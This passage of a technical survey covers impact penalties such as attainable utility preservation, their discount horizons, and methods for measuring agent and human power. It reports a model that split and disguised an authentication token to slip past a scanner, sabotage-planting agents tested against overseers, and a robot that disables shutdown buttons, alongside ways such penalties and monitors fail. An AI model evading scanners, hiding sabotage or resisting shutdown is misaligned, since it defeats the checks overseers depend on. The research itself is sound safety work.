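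The choice of δ can matter more for a penalty than it did for learning. In the earlier example, state A has 4 options one step away, and state B has 20 options behind 5 forced steps. With H = 32, the discounted sum ranks B above A only if δ is greater than about 0.86. At δ = 0.8, a penalty on gains would therefore be zero for a move from A to B, even though the sum includes horizons at which B has five times as many options.

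## Experiments with trained agents and the cost of learning distant values

Researchers could calculate the maps of empowerment and POWER exactly because the worlds were small. But a trained agent has to estimate its attainable utilities from experience, and the estimates for distant rewards are the hardest to get right. In two studies, from 2019 and 2020, training agents under an AUP penalty reduced side effects, but neither tested whether the penalty would stop an agent from building up power over a long period.

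### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the 2019 version of AUP in five small gridworlds. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

| Environment | Task | Side effect to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach the goal | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good |
| Damage | Reach the goal | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth |
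| Correction | Reach the goal | Disabling the off-switch, which otherwise ends the episode after two steps |
| Offset | Take a vase off a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach the goal | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent never observed this penalty. In Correction, the agent scores best by leaving the task unfinished, because it can reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

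Each trial used its own set of 30 auxiliary reward functions, which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The default settings were γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. A model-free agent, which learns by trial and error and can't simulate its world, learned the auxiliary values over 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes, then mostly chose the action that looked best under the penalized reward for the last 2,000.

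The other AUP agents used the same learned values but also had a perfect model of the world. They planned 9 steps ahead and used no-op rollouts up to step 9. Three of them each changed one part of the design, with two using a different baseline and the third counting only decreases in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues also tested a standard agent with no penalty and an agent that used relative reachability, an earlier penalty on lost access to states.

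| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
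| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Model-free AUP had no rollout and failed Correction for the reason shown in the off-switch calculation. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. But with λ that high, no agent would finish a task by reaching the goal, because doing so ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, giving the agent a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ. Raising λ therefore can't make up for a missing rollout.

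Researchers at DeepMind ran a similar comparison with their own code. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on the DeepMind Safety Research blog, reports that the two sets of results agree, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch environment. The findings about baselines are therefore fairly reliable for worlds of this size. They provide little evidence about the horizon, because every AUP agent in the table used the same γ.

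### What happened when γ changed

Turner and colleagues varied γ for the model-free agent only. The extreme case shows why low values penalized ordinary movement heavily. If an auxiliary value counted only the reward of the next cell, the random rewards of two cells would differ by 1/3 on average, while the average reward is 1/2. The scaled penalty for a single step would therefore be about 0.67. With λ = 0.67, the agent would lose 0.45 per step, so it would lose more in three steps than it would gain by reaching the goal. At γ = 0.996, a reversible step incurs almost no penalty.

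In Options, the agent did best at γ ≈ 0.996, and its performance fell as γ approached 1. The formula alone wouldn't predict this, because a longer horizon makes a permanent loss, such as a crate stuck in a corner, count for more. Turner and colleagues attribute the fall to sample complexity, the amount of experience the agent needs to learn the auxiliary values.

A simple case shows how quickly that amount grows. Suppose the agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. Q-learning replaces its estimate for a state with the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. (That is the rule with a learning rate of 1, the default in the study.) If the estimate starts at zero, then after k updates it is

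$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the value the agent would get if it counted only the next k rewards. The number of updates acts as a cutoff on top of the discount. To reach 90% of the correct value, the agent needs 22 updates at γ = 0.9, 575 at γ = 0.996 and about 23,000 at γ = 0.9999. The 6,000 episodes contain at most 120,000 steps, and the agent has to spread them over all its states and actions.

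Partly learned values can also produce penalties that the formula doesn't contain. Suppose the agent has updated its estimate for the rewarding state 575 times, but last updated its estimate for the adjacent cell after the 300th of those updates. The two estimates then differ by about 51, while the true difference is 1.

Turner met a problem of this kind in an early version of the experiments, described in *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*. An agent that was supposed to let a person eat some sushi interfered at one setting of its impact budget. Planning agents that used the learned auxiliary values behaved well with the same budget. Turner suspected that the first agent went wrong because it was still learning those values while it acted, and he later confirmed this.

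The γ sweep also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty horizon, because the model-free agent uses the same γ for its task and for the auxiliary values. Each change of γ therefore also changed how heavily the agent discounted the reward for reaching a goal several steps away. Nobody has published a sweep in these worlds that varies only the penalty's horizon and holds the planning horizon fixed.

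### What 20 steps leave out

Short rollouts are enough in these environments because interacting with a crate, switch or vase takes only a few steps. Correction is the only one of the five environments where the agent can gain something that resembles power, and it does so within two steps. The other four test for damage, offsetting and interference with other processes. An agent whose penalty excluded everything beyond step 20 could have passed the same tests, because no episode runs longer than that. The table therefore doesn't show whether a penalty with γ = 0.996 would register power 50 or 500 steps away.

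### Relative reachability with and without a discount

The AUP study has no agent without a discount. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* includes some, because its penalty still makes sense when the discount factor is 1. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps the agent needs under policy π. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. With γ_r = 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting to y, so the horizon has no limit.

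If an agent permanently loses access to a state 50 steps away, that state's reachability falls by 0.61 at γ_r = 0.99 and by 1 without a discount. If the agent only moves one step further from the state, reachability falls by 0.006 at γ_r = 0.99 and does not change without a discount. The undiscounted penalty therefore counts permanent losses in full at any distance and does not count movement, which matches Turner's results for POWER at γ = 1.

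The experiments compared γ_r = 0.99 with γ_r = 1 over 20 runs per setting, using the best weight for each penalty. The discount made little difference in an environment with a plate of sushi on a conveyor belt, and both versions kept the agent from pushing a box into a corner. The discount mattered when an agent with an inaction baseline rescued a vase, because an undiscounted penalty on losses alone left the agent with no penalty to offset. This also explains why relative reachability failed the Offset environment in the AUP study, which used γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues note that the undiscounted version passes.

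In the off-switch environment, the discount didn't matter. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch at both values of γ_r if their relative reachability penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. So an unlimited horizon doesn't stop an agent from disabling the switch if the penalty ignores gains.

The experiments left out undiscounted attainable utility because of "convergence issues". The update rule may explain this, since it raises a state's value to the state's own reward plus γ_r times a neighboring state's value whenever that sum is higher. With γ_r = 1 and positive rewards, an agent that goes round in a loop can raise these values forever. Learning caused trouble even at γ_r = 0.99, where an agent with one attainable utility penalty sometimes avoided putting the vase back, although the penalty should have failed to prevent this.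 *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes this result as surprising and again suggests poor convergence as the likely cause. Poorly learned values can therefore make a penalty look either better or worse than its formula is.

Reachability is easier to learn at long distances. When the agent sees a new transition, it immediately updates every pair of states that the transition connects, however far apart they are. But it has to store a number for every pair, or a million numbers for 1,000 states. It also starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other, so its estimates leave out any route it hasn't discovered.

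### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on a larger scale in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, where storing every pair is impractical. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. The agent sees a 25 × 25 window of cells, moves around, and creates or destroys cells. It earns rewards for building gray patterns or removing red ones. The side effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns, which do not affect its reward.

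Turner and colleagues couldn't learn 30 random goals in a world this large, so they used one. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress the resulting images into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the auxiliary Q-values for 1 million steps. Finally, they froze this network and trained the agent on the penalized task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

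They compared the results with those of PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | slightly higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building, with cells that appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing, easy | about equal | about 75% |

These are good results for an auxiliary goal that has nothing to do with green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable utility of many goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to measure the damage. But they couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, when more goals had helped in the gridworlds. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving. They also evaluated the agents mostly in the environments where they had trained them.

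SafeLife provides weaker evidence about distant power than the gridworlds do. The discount factor was 0.97, an effective horizon of 33 steps, and most of the settings followed the game's defaults. In the building task with more green cells, episodes under AUP averaged about 780 steps. At this discount factor, a reward 100 steps away keeps 5% of its value, and one 780 steps away keeps almost none. The agent also had no rollout, although disturbances in SafeLife often spread over many steps. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's more distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values.

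Both studies are old by the standards of machine learning, and few researchers have tested AUP since. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* returned to the penalty in 2026. Most of the recent evidence on learning distant values comes from work unrelated to penalties, in which researchers want agents to reach distant goals and find that the agents can't.

### A small difference between two large numbers

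An AUP penalty depends on the difference between two Q-values. In the 50-step corridor, the first step toward the room changes attainable utility by γ^50, while the value of being in the room is 1/(1−γ). A network that fits the whole range of values may well make errors proportional to the largest ones. The table shows the size of the first step's change relative to the value of being in the room.

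The last column gives the number of sampled futures the agent needs per action before the standard error of the difference falls to half the signal. This assumes that every step also brings a random reward with a standard deviation of 1, and that the agent estimates each Q-value by averaging the discounted totals of the sampled futures. These figures are a calculation for the corridor, not a published result.

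| γ | Signal of the first step | Value of the room | Signal as a share of that value | Sampled futures per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05% | 1.6 million |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 50 | 0.73% | 1,500 |
| 0.996 | 0.82 | 250 | 0.33% | 1,500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 40,000 |

At γ = 0.9, the signal is tiny because the room is so far away. At γ = 0.9999, the signal is close to its maximum of 1, but the values around it are a thousand times larger than at γ = 0.9, and the sum of many random rewards obscures it. Even with the best γ for each distance, the signal from a room d steps away is only about 0.37/d of the room's value, which is less than 0.04% at 1,000 steps.

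The problem is also known outside the literature on penalties. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that as γ approaches 1, the variance of the updates grows sharply and training becomes slow and unstable. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, study agents that learn to reach any state on request. They point out that the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal, which makes it harder to identify the best action from Q-values.

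A small error in a Q-value is harmless to an agent trained only to reach a goal, as long as the best action still has the highest Q-value. AUP uses the size of the difference between Q-values, and because it takes the absolute value, positive and negative errors don't cancel. Suppose γ = 0.996 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.5, or 1% of the room's value. The average penalty is then 2.82 for a step that changes nothing and 2.90 for the first step toward the room.

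Using 30 auxiliary goals would make this penalty steadier but wouldn't remove the 2.82. Only the no-op avoids this penalty, because comparing it with itself always gives zero. Errors in the estimates therefore push the agent toward doing nothing, without helping the penalty detect distant power. In practice, the errors for two actions in the same state are often similar, which reduces the problem.

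Turner and colleagues suggest a possible remedy as future work. The agent could learn the difference from inaction directly, rather than learning two Q-values and subtracting them. The network would then have to fit numbers around 1 instead of 250, but the agent would still have to discover that the room exists.

### Errors that build up with distance

Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the next. Any error in the second estimate passes into the first. If each update adds an error of up to ε, the total error e can be as large as ε + γe, which gives a maximum of ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.996, the maximum is 2.5, three times the signal from the room.

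In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data solves this. They gave four standard algorithms up to one billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times more than usual. None could solve all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Making one algorithm's networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve them either.

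To isolate the cause, they built a combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. One action moves the agent one step forward and the other returns it to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead at each update, so an estimate passes through 1/64 as many updates as it travels back from the goal. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary Q-learning's performance worsened faster than the 64-step version's, and its Q-values contained larger errors.

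This applies directly to auxiliary values, because a Q-function for reaching a given state is an attainable utility. The remedy is harder to transfer, because a 64-step update uses the rewards that the recorded behavior collected. In the lock experiment, the data contained optimal behavior. If an agent's past behavior was poor, such an update can understate the best the agent could achieve, which is what a power penalty has to measure.

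An agent with a model of its world avoids some of these problems, but errors in the model can distort its value estimates. If the model wrongly gives every step a 1% chance of trapping the agent, the agent undervalues a room 5 steps away by 5% and a room 50 steps away by 39%.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give a general bound. They compare the policy that is optimal in the real world, π*, with the policy π̂ that is optimal according to the model. After k steps from the same state s, the probabilities of where the agent ends up differ by at most

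$$\left\|P^{\pi^*}_{s,k} - P^{\hat\pi}_{s,k}\right\|_1 \le 2 - 2\left(1-\hat\delta/2\right)^{k}$$

Here δ̂ is the largest such difference that a single disagreement between the two policies can cause in one step. The scale runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the policies lead to entirely different states. With δ̂ = 0.02, the bound is 0.02 after one step, 0.19 after 10 and 1.27 after 100. In a deterministic world, one wrong move to a different state makes δ̂ equal to 2, so the bound guarantees nothing.

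This is an upper limit, and a real model may do much better. But a power penalty relies on the comparison that the bound describes. If the model's best plan for an auxiliary goal differs from the true best plan, the agent will misjudge what it could achieve, and the bound allows a larger difference the further ahead the agent looks.

### Why designers shorten the horizon

These difficulties give designers a practical reason to choose a smaller γ. Lefebvre and Durand divide the loss from planning in an imperfect model into a bias, which comes from planning over too short a horizon, and a variance, which comes from errors in the model. Every finite world has a threshold for γ above which the optimal policy no longer changes. Above that threshold, a longer horizon can't reduce the bias further, but errors in the model still cause losses.

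Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random worlds with 10 states each, then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. The threshold tended to fall as they merged more states. When all states looked alike to the agent, an agent that considered only the next reward did as well as any other.

They also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with different discount factors and different amounts of noise in the sensors. Without noise, the agents with the longest horizon, γ = 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, agents with shorter horizons could do better. With heavy noise, none learned the task.

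For a power penalty, this is a bad incentive. The threshold depends on which policy is best for the task and doesn't account for power that the task doesn't require. If the agent's sensors are noisy, a designer who tunes γ for performance will tend to lower it. If the penalty uses the same γ, as in AUP's basic learning rule, it will then count less of the agent's distant power, even though the noise hasn't made that power less dangerous.

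Keeping short and long horizons in one network may also hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues trained agents on goals at different distances, then had a perfect planner give them only nearby goals, one after another. Agents that had trained on more distant goals were worse at reaching the nearby ones. The drop was severe for agents that learned by imitating recorded behavior and milder for those that used reinforcement learning.

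Their explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about what to do now. If the agent has to put three objects in place, six different orders lead to the same arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't indicate which object to pick up first. A network trained on many such goals learns to rely less on the goal in general. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second network on nearby goals only and using it as a teacher. They studied how well agents act, not how well they estimate a penalty, but a designer who trains one network on auxiliary goals at all distances should check whether the distant goals make its estimates for nearby ones worse.

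Another option is to change the shape of the discount to a hyperbolic one, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t). Distant power would then keep some weight without a γ close to 1. At 500 steps the weight is 0.2%, whereas with γ = 0.9 it is practically zero. But hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that a constant reward adds up to an infinite total, so Moghimi and colleagues first have to assume a known end point. For endless tasks, they use the hyperbolic discount up to a chosen step and an ordinary one after that.

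Hyperbolic discounting also reverses preferences over time. With these weights, an agent offered $1 now or $1.10 one step later takes the $1, but if both offers are 365 steps further away, it prefers to wait for the $1.10. Moghimi and colleagues show that the best policy must therefore depend on the time as well as the state. An agent with such a penalty would have to learn auxiliary values for each state at each time, which requires even more experience. Moghimi and colleagues can approximate the hyperbolic curve by combining values learned at several ordinary discount factors, and they report better scores on Atari games than an earlier method that ignored the time. So agents can learn values for several horizons at once in fairly complex environments, at least when they use those values to pursue a task.

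### The horizon that the agent has learned

All these calculations assume that the agent has visited the source of power. If it learns about the 50-step corridor by choosing at random between walking forward, walking back and standing still, it needs 3,825 actions on average to reach the room for the first time. If every episode starts at the entrance and ends after 20 steps, as in the gridworlds, it never reaches the room. If its estimates also start at zero, they stay at zero, and so does the penalty for every step down the corridor, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.9999.

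With one-step updates, the agent has to walk the whole corridor about 50 times before its estimate at the entrance changes. The first visit to the room changes only the estimate for the room itself, and each further walk carries the information back by one state.

The horizon of the penalty an agent learns can therefore be shorter than the one in the formula, and this can't be seen from γ alone. Setting γ = 0.9999 gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, but if the agent's experience extends only 20 steps, the learned penalty doesn't account for anything beyond them.

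An agent can also end up planning further ahead than its penalty reaches if it keeps learning after the penalty's auxiliary network has stopped. In SafeLife, both used γ = 0.97, but the auxiliary network learned for 1 million steps and then stayed fixed, while the agent trained for another 3.9 million. During that time, an agent can find routes that the auxiliary network never learned to value.

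## Language-model agents and measures of long-term human power

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or opening a web page. Its states are texts, so researchers can't list them all or compute exact values for them. It may also take far more steps than the agents in SafeLife. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions can unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 60,000 steps in a week, six times the effective horizon at γ = 0.9999.

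### Overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-functions with scores from overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a numerical score, such as a smaller language model that rates how suspicious a piece of code looks. At each step, the agent has several candidate actions, including a baseline such as deferring to a person. The penalty Δ(s, a) sums the absolute differences between each overseer's scores for the action and for the baseline.

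The agent takes the candidate with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. The penalty has no SCALE, because the method keeps adjusting λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, measures the harm done at step t. The designer chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η, which sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore reverse the increase from one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near 1 in 20.

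These formulas contain no γ or cutoff, so the penalty's time horizon depends on what each overseer takes into account, and a designer can't determine that from a score. Q-functions with a known γ can also serve as overseers, and the penalty then has their horizon.

### A guarantee about the average step

The method comes with a proof that the average loss over the first t + 1 steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

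where λ̄ is a value of λ high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. But it limits the average loss per step, not the chance that an episode ends in disaster. At α = 0.05, an agent can do harm in 50 of 1,000 steps and still meet the target. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

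The proof assumes that the baseline is harmless and that every other action has a penalty above zero. Power that lies far in the future can violate the second assumption. Suppose an agent needs 50 permissions to take control of a system, and the overseers give each request the same score as doing nothing. The penalty is then zero, so no value of λ deters the agent. If none of the requests counts as a loss, λ also falls with each one.

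If the overseers notice only a slight difference, the guarantee still holds but may take too long to become useful. Suppose a harmful action's U is 1 higher than the baseline's. With a penalty of 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough to deter it. With a penalty of 0.005, as for the first step in the 50-step corridor at γ = 0.9, λ has to reach 200. If λ starts at 0, this takes about 21 harmful actions with the larger penalty and about 2,100 with the smaller one. After 1,000 steps, the second term of the bound is 0.02 with the larger penalty. With the smaller one it is 2, so the bound is uninformative, since the loss never exceeds 1.

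The paper extends the guarantee to losses that become known up to D steps late, which adds D/(t+1) to the bound. A delay of 200 steps therefore adds about 20 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The loss must also be traceable to a single action, so the guarantee does not cover harm that comes only from a combination of actions.

OpenAI reports such a case from internal use of a long-running model. A scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session.

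Such a monitor can help with plans made of small steps, because it evaluates the latest step together with the earlier ones. However, it checks what the agent has already done, whereas a power penalty estimates what the agent could do next. In a replay of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no detection rates.

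### Software patches and text games

The main test of the overseer method used 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub problems. For each issue, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each received the patch and four random files from the project. Choosing a patch with a planted vulnerability counted as a loss of 1, and the least-effort patch was the baseline.

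A second test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Five overseers each rated the available actions on a different ethical dimension. The loss was the number of violations beyond those of the least harmful option. The table gives the results for the software issues and for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, with ten runs of 100 steps.

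| Setting | Vulnerable patches | Issues solved | Violations in the game | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates of harm are close to their targets, but in the software test the agent solved only about half as many issues at α = 0.05 as it did without a penalty. In a second game, the same target cut violations from 30% to 6.1% and the reward from 435 to 316.

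In the software test, the method counts each issue as one step, though the agent could spend up to 12 turns on it. The guarantee therefore covers complete tasks, but the issues are independent, so the agent can't build up power from one to the next. A designer could also count a week-long task as one step, but 300 such steps in a row would take almost six years. In the games, earlier choices affect later ones, but the loss counts each action separately.

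A hidden vulnerability is a form of delayed power, because it has no effect until someone exploits it. In the experiment, the researchers knew about the loss immediately because they knew which patches the agent had been told to sabotage, but in ordinary use people might not discover it for years.

Of the paper's experiments, only the direct comparison with AUP has a defined horizon. In it, an agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid inhabited by eight species whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons. The overseers are Q-functions with γ = 0.99, and the loss records whether the agent harms any animals in the cell it enters. The agent caused harm in 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62 with a fixed λ of 0.2, compared with 22.9% and 70 with an adjustable λ. This suggests that adjusting λ helps when the danger changes over time, but the harm here is immediate, and none of the paper's experiments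 tested power that lay beyond a penalty's horizon.

### Empowerment estimated from recorded runs

Another approach is to estimate an agent's empowerment from records of its behavior, as Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) do in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the amount of information that one action gives about a later state. They draw the number of steps between the two at random, so that a state k steps ahead has a weight of (1−γ)γ^k:

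$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^k \log_2\frac{P(s_{t+k}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+k}\mid s_t)}\right]$$

The fraction compares the later state's probability after this action with its average probability given the agent's usual behavior. Like discounted empowerment, the measure covers many horizons at once. If a choice makes a difference of 1 bit, but only from d steps onward, it adds γ^d bits to the measure. Song and colleagues used γ = 0.9 to compute the maximum possible empowerment in a puzzle. With that value and d = 50, the choice adds about 0.005 bits.

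To estimate the fraction from text, they train networks to pick out the observation that actually followed when it is mixed with random ones. The networks do this once with the agent's action given and once without it, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much the action mattered. In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the computed values.

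They then applied the method to WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites. In three of its four domains, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relationship. One model had high empowerment partly because 40% of its runs left the test site for the real internet. In a set of customer-service tasks that every model nearly always failed, the weakest models had the highest empowerment estimates because their invalid commands produced many different error messages.

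The test most relevant to power penalties involved a login. Song and colleagues changed a WebArena site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, while invalid attempts averaged −0.09 bits. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The method thus gave a higher estimate to the action that gained access, without any instruction to look for logins.

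The difference between valid and invalid entries was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest this is because a username gives no access until the password follows. There were also only 22 invalid usernames, so the data can't show whether the measure overlooks the first step of a sequence.

Used as a penalty, this measure would not penalize an agent for taking over a system if it did so at every opportunity, whatever the value of γ. Unlike ordinary empowerment, which depends on what an agent could do, effective empowerment depends on what it usually does. By the formula, an action the agent takes with probability p in a given state can score at most log₂(1/p) bits, so an action it takes three times out of four scores at most 0.42 bits, and one it always takes scores 0.

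The length of the recorded runs also limits the estimator, which can pair an action only with later events in the same run. Successful WebArena runs averaged between 14 and 22 steps, and successful logins took about 12. The login opened the administrator's panel immediately, and no test involved power that would arrive after the horizon.

### Measuring people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose rewarding an agent for the power that people have. The formula does not measure the agent's own power. A goal is an event that a person might want to bring about, and V_h(s, g) is the discounted probability that person h achieves goal g from state s. The person's power in bits is

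$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

With ζ = 2, the value in their experiment, someone who can achieve any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits. Someone who has only a 50% chance with each has 0 bits. The robot's reward at each step, and the total it tries to raise, are

$$U_r(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}, \qquad V_r = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,t}\,U_r(s_t)$$

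The exponent ξ discourages the robot from leaving any one person with little power. The exponent η, which is unrelated to the η that adjusts λ, is above 1 and discourages the robot from trading people's power at one time for more at another. "Soft" maximization means the robot favors better actions without always choosing the best one.

This measure has two horizons, each set by a discount factor. γ_h reduces the weight of goals that take a person a long time to achieve, and γ_r reduces the weight of people's power at later times. Squaring the probabilities also shortens the horizon set by γ_h. At γ_h = 0.99, a goal 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value before squaring and about 37% after.

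In a small world where no state can recur, a computer can find all these values by backward induction, working back from the final states. For each state, it estimates what a person would expect from each action if the robot responded in the worst way its commitments allow. From this it predicts the person's behavior, allowing for habits and mistakes. It then works out the robot's policy, the chance that the person achieves each goal under that policy, and the resulting power. Each value depends only on the current state and later ones, so one pass is enough. In worlds with loops, the equations can have several solutions, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether learning will always converge.

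One of their examples shows how the horizon affects behavior. A robot can ask a person to confirm an order before carrying it out, and the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time. At γ_h = 0.99, the robot asks for confirmation twice. By the same formula, it would ask once at γ_h = 0.9 and three times at 0.999. As γ_h approaches 1, the penalty for delay approaches zero, and the number of confirmations grows without limit.

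In another example, the robot can enable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. If people have 100 options with its help, γ_r is 0.99 and they have a 1% chance of pressing each button at any step, it usually enables only the pause button. If people would have almost no options without its help, it disables both, so being useful to people gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

A further case shows why people's power can't be used to measure the agent's. The robot opens boxes of switches that each control part of the world, but people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. It gives people the switches they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over useless ones would delay the next box. If each box has ten switches and people can read three, then after 20 boxes people have 60 switches and the robot has 140. The robot's reward has risen throughout,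 although a penalty on its own power could have counted the 140 switches.

Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from a goal the robot had no information about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Both discount factors were 0.99, so the effective horizon was about 100 steps, which should easily cover the few moves needed.

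In this experiment and the worked examples, every change in people's power falls within the horizon, but one example is easy to extend. In it, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds slightly to the person's options, but taking it removes nearly all of them. With 100 options and γ_r = 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million. If the coma began 200 steps after the person took the pill, the robot would accept a risk about seven times as high. At γ_r = 0.9, it would provide the delayed pill even if the person were certain to take it.
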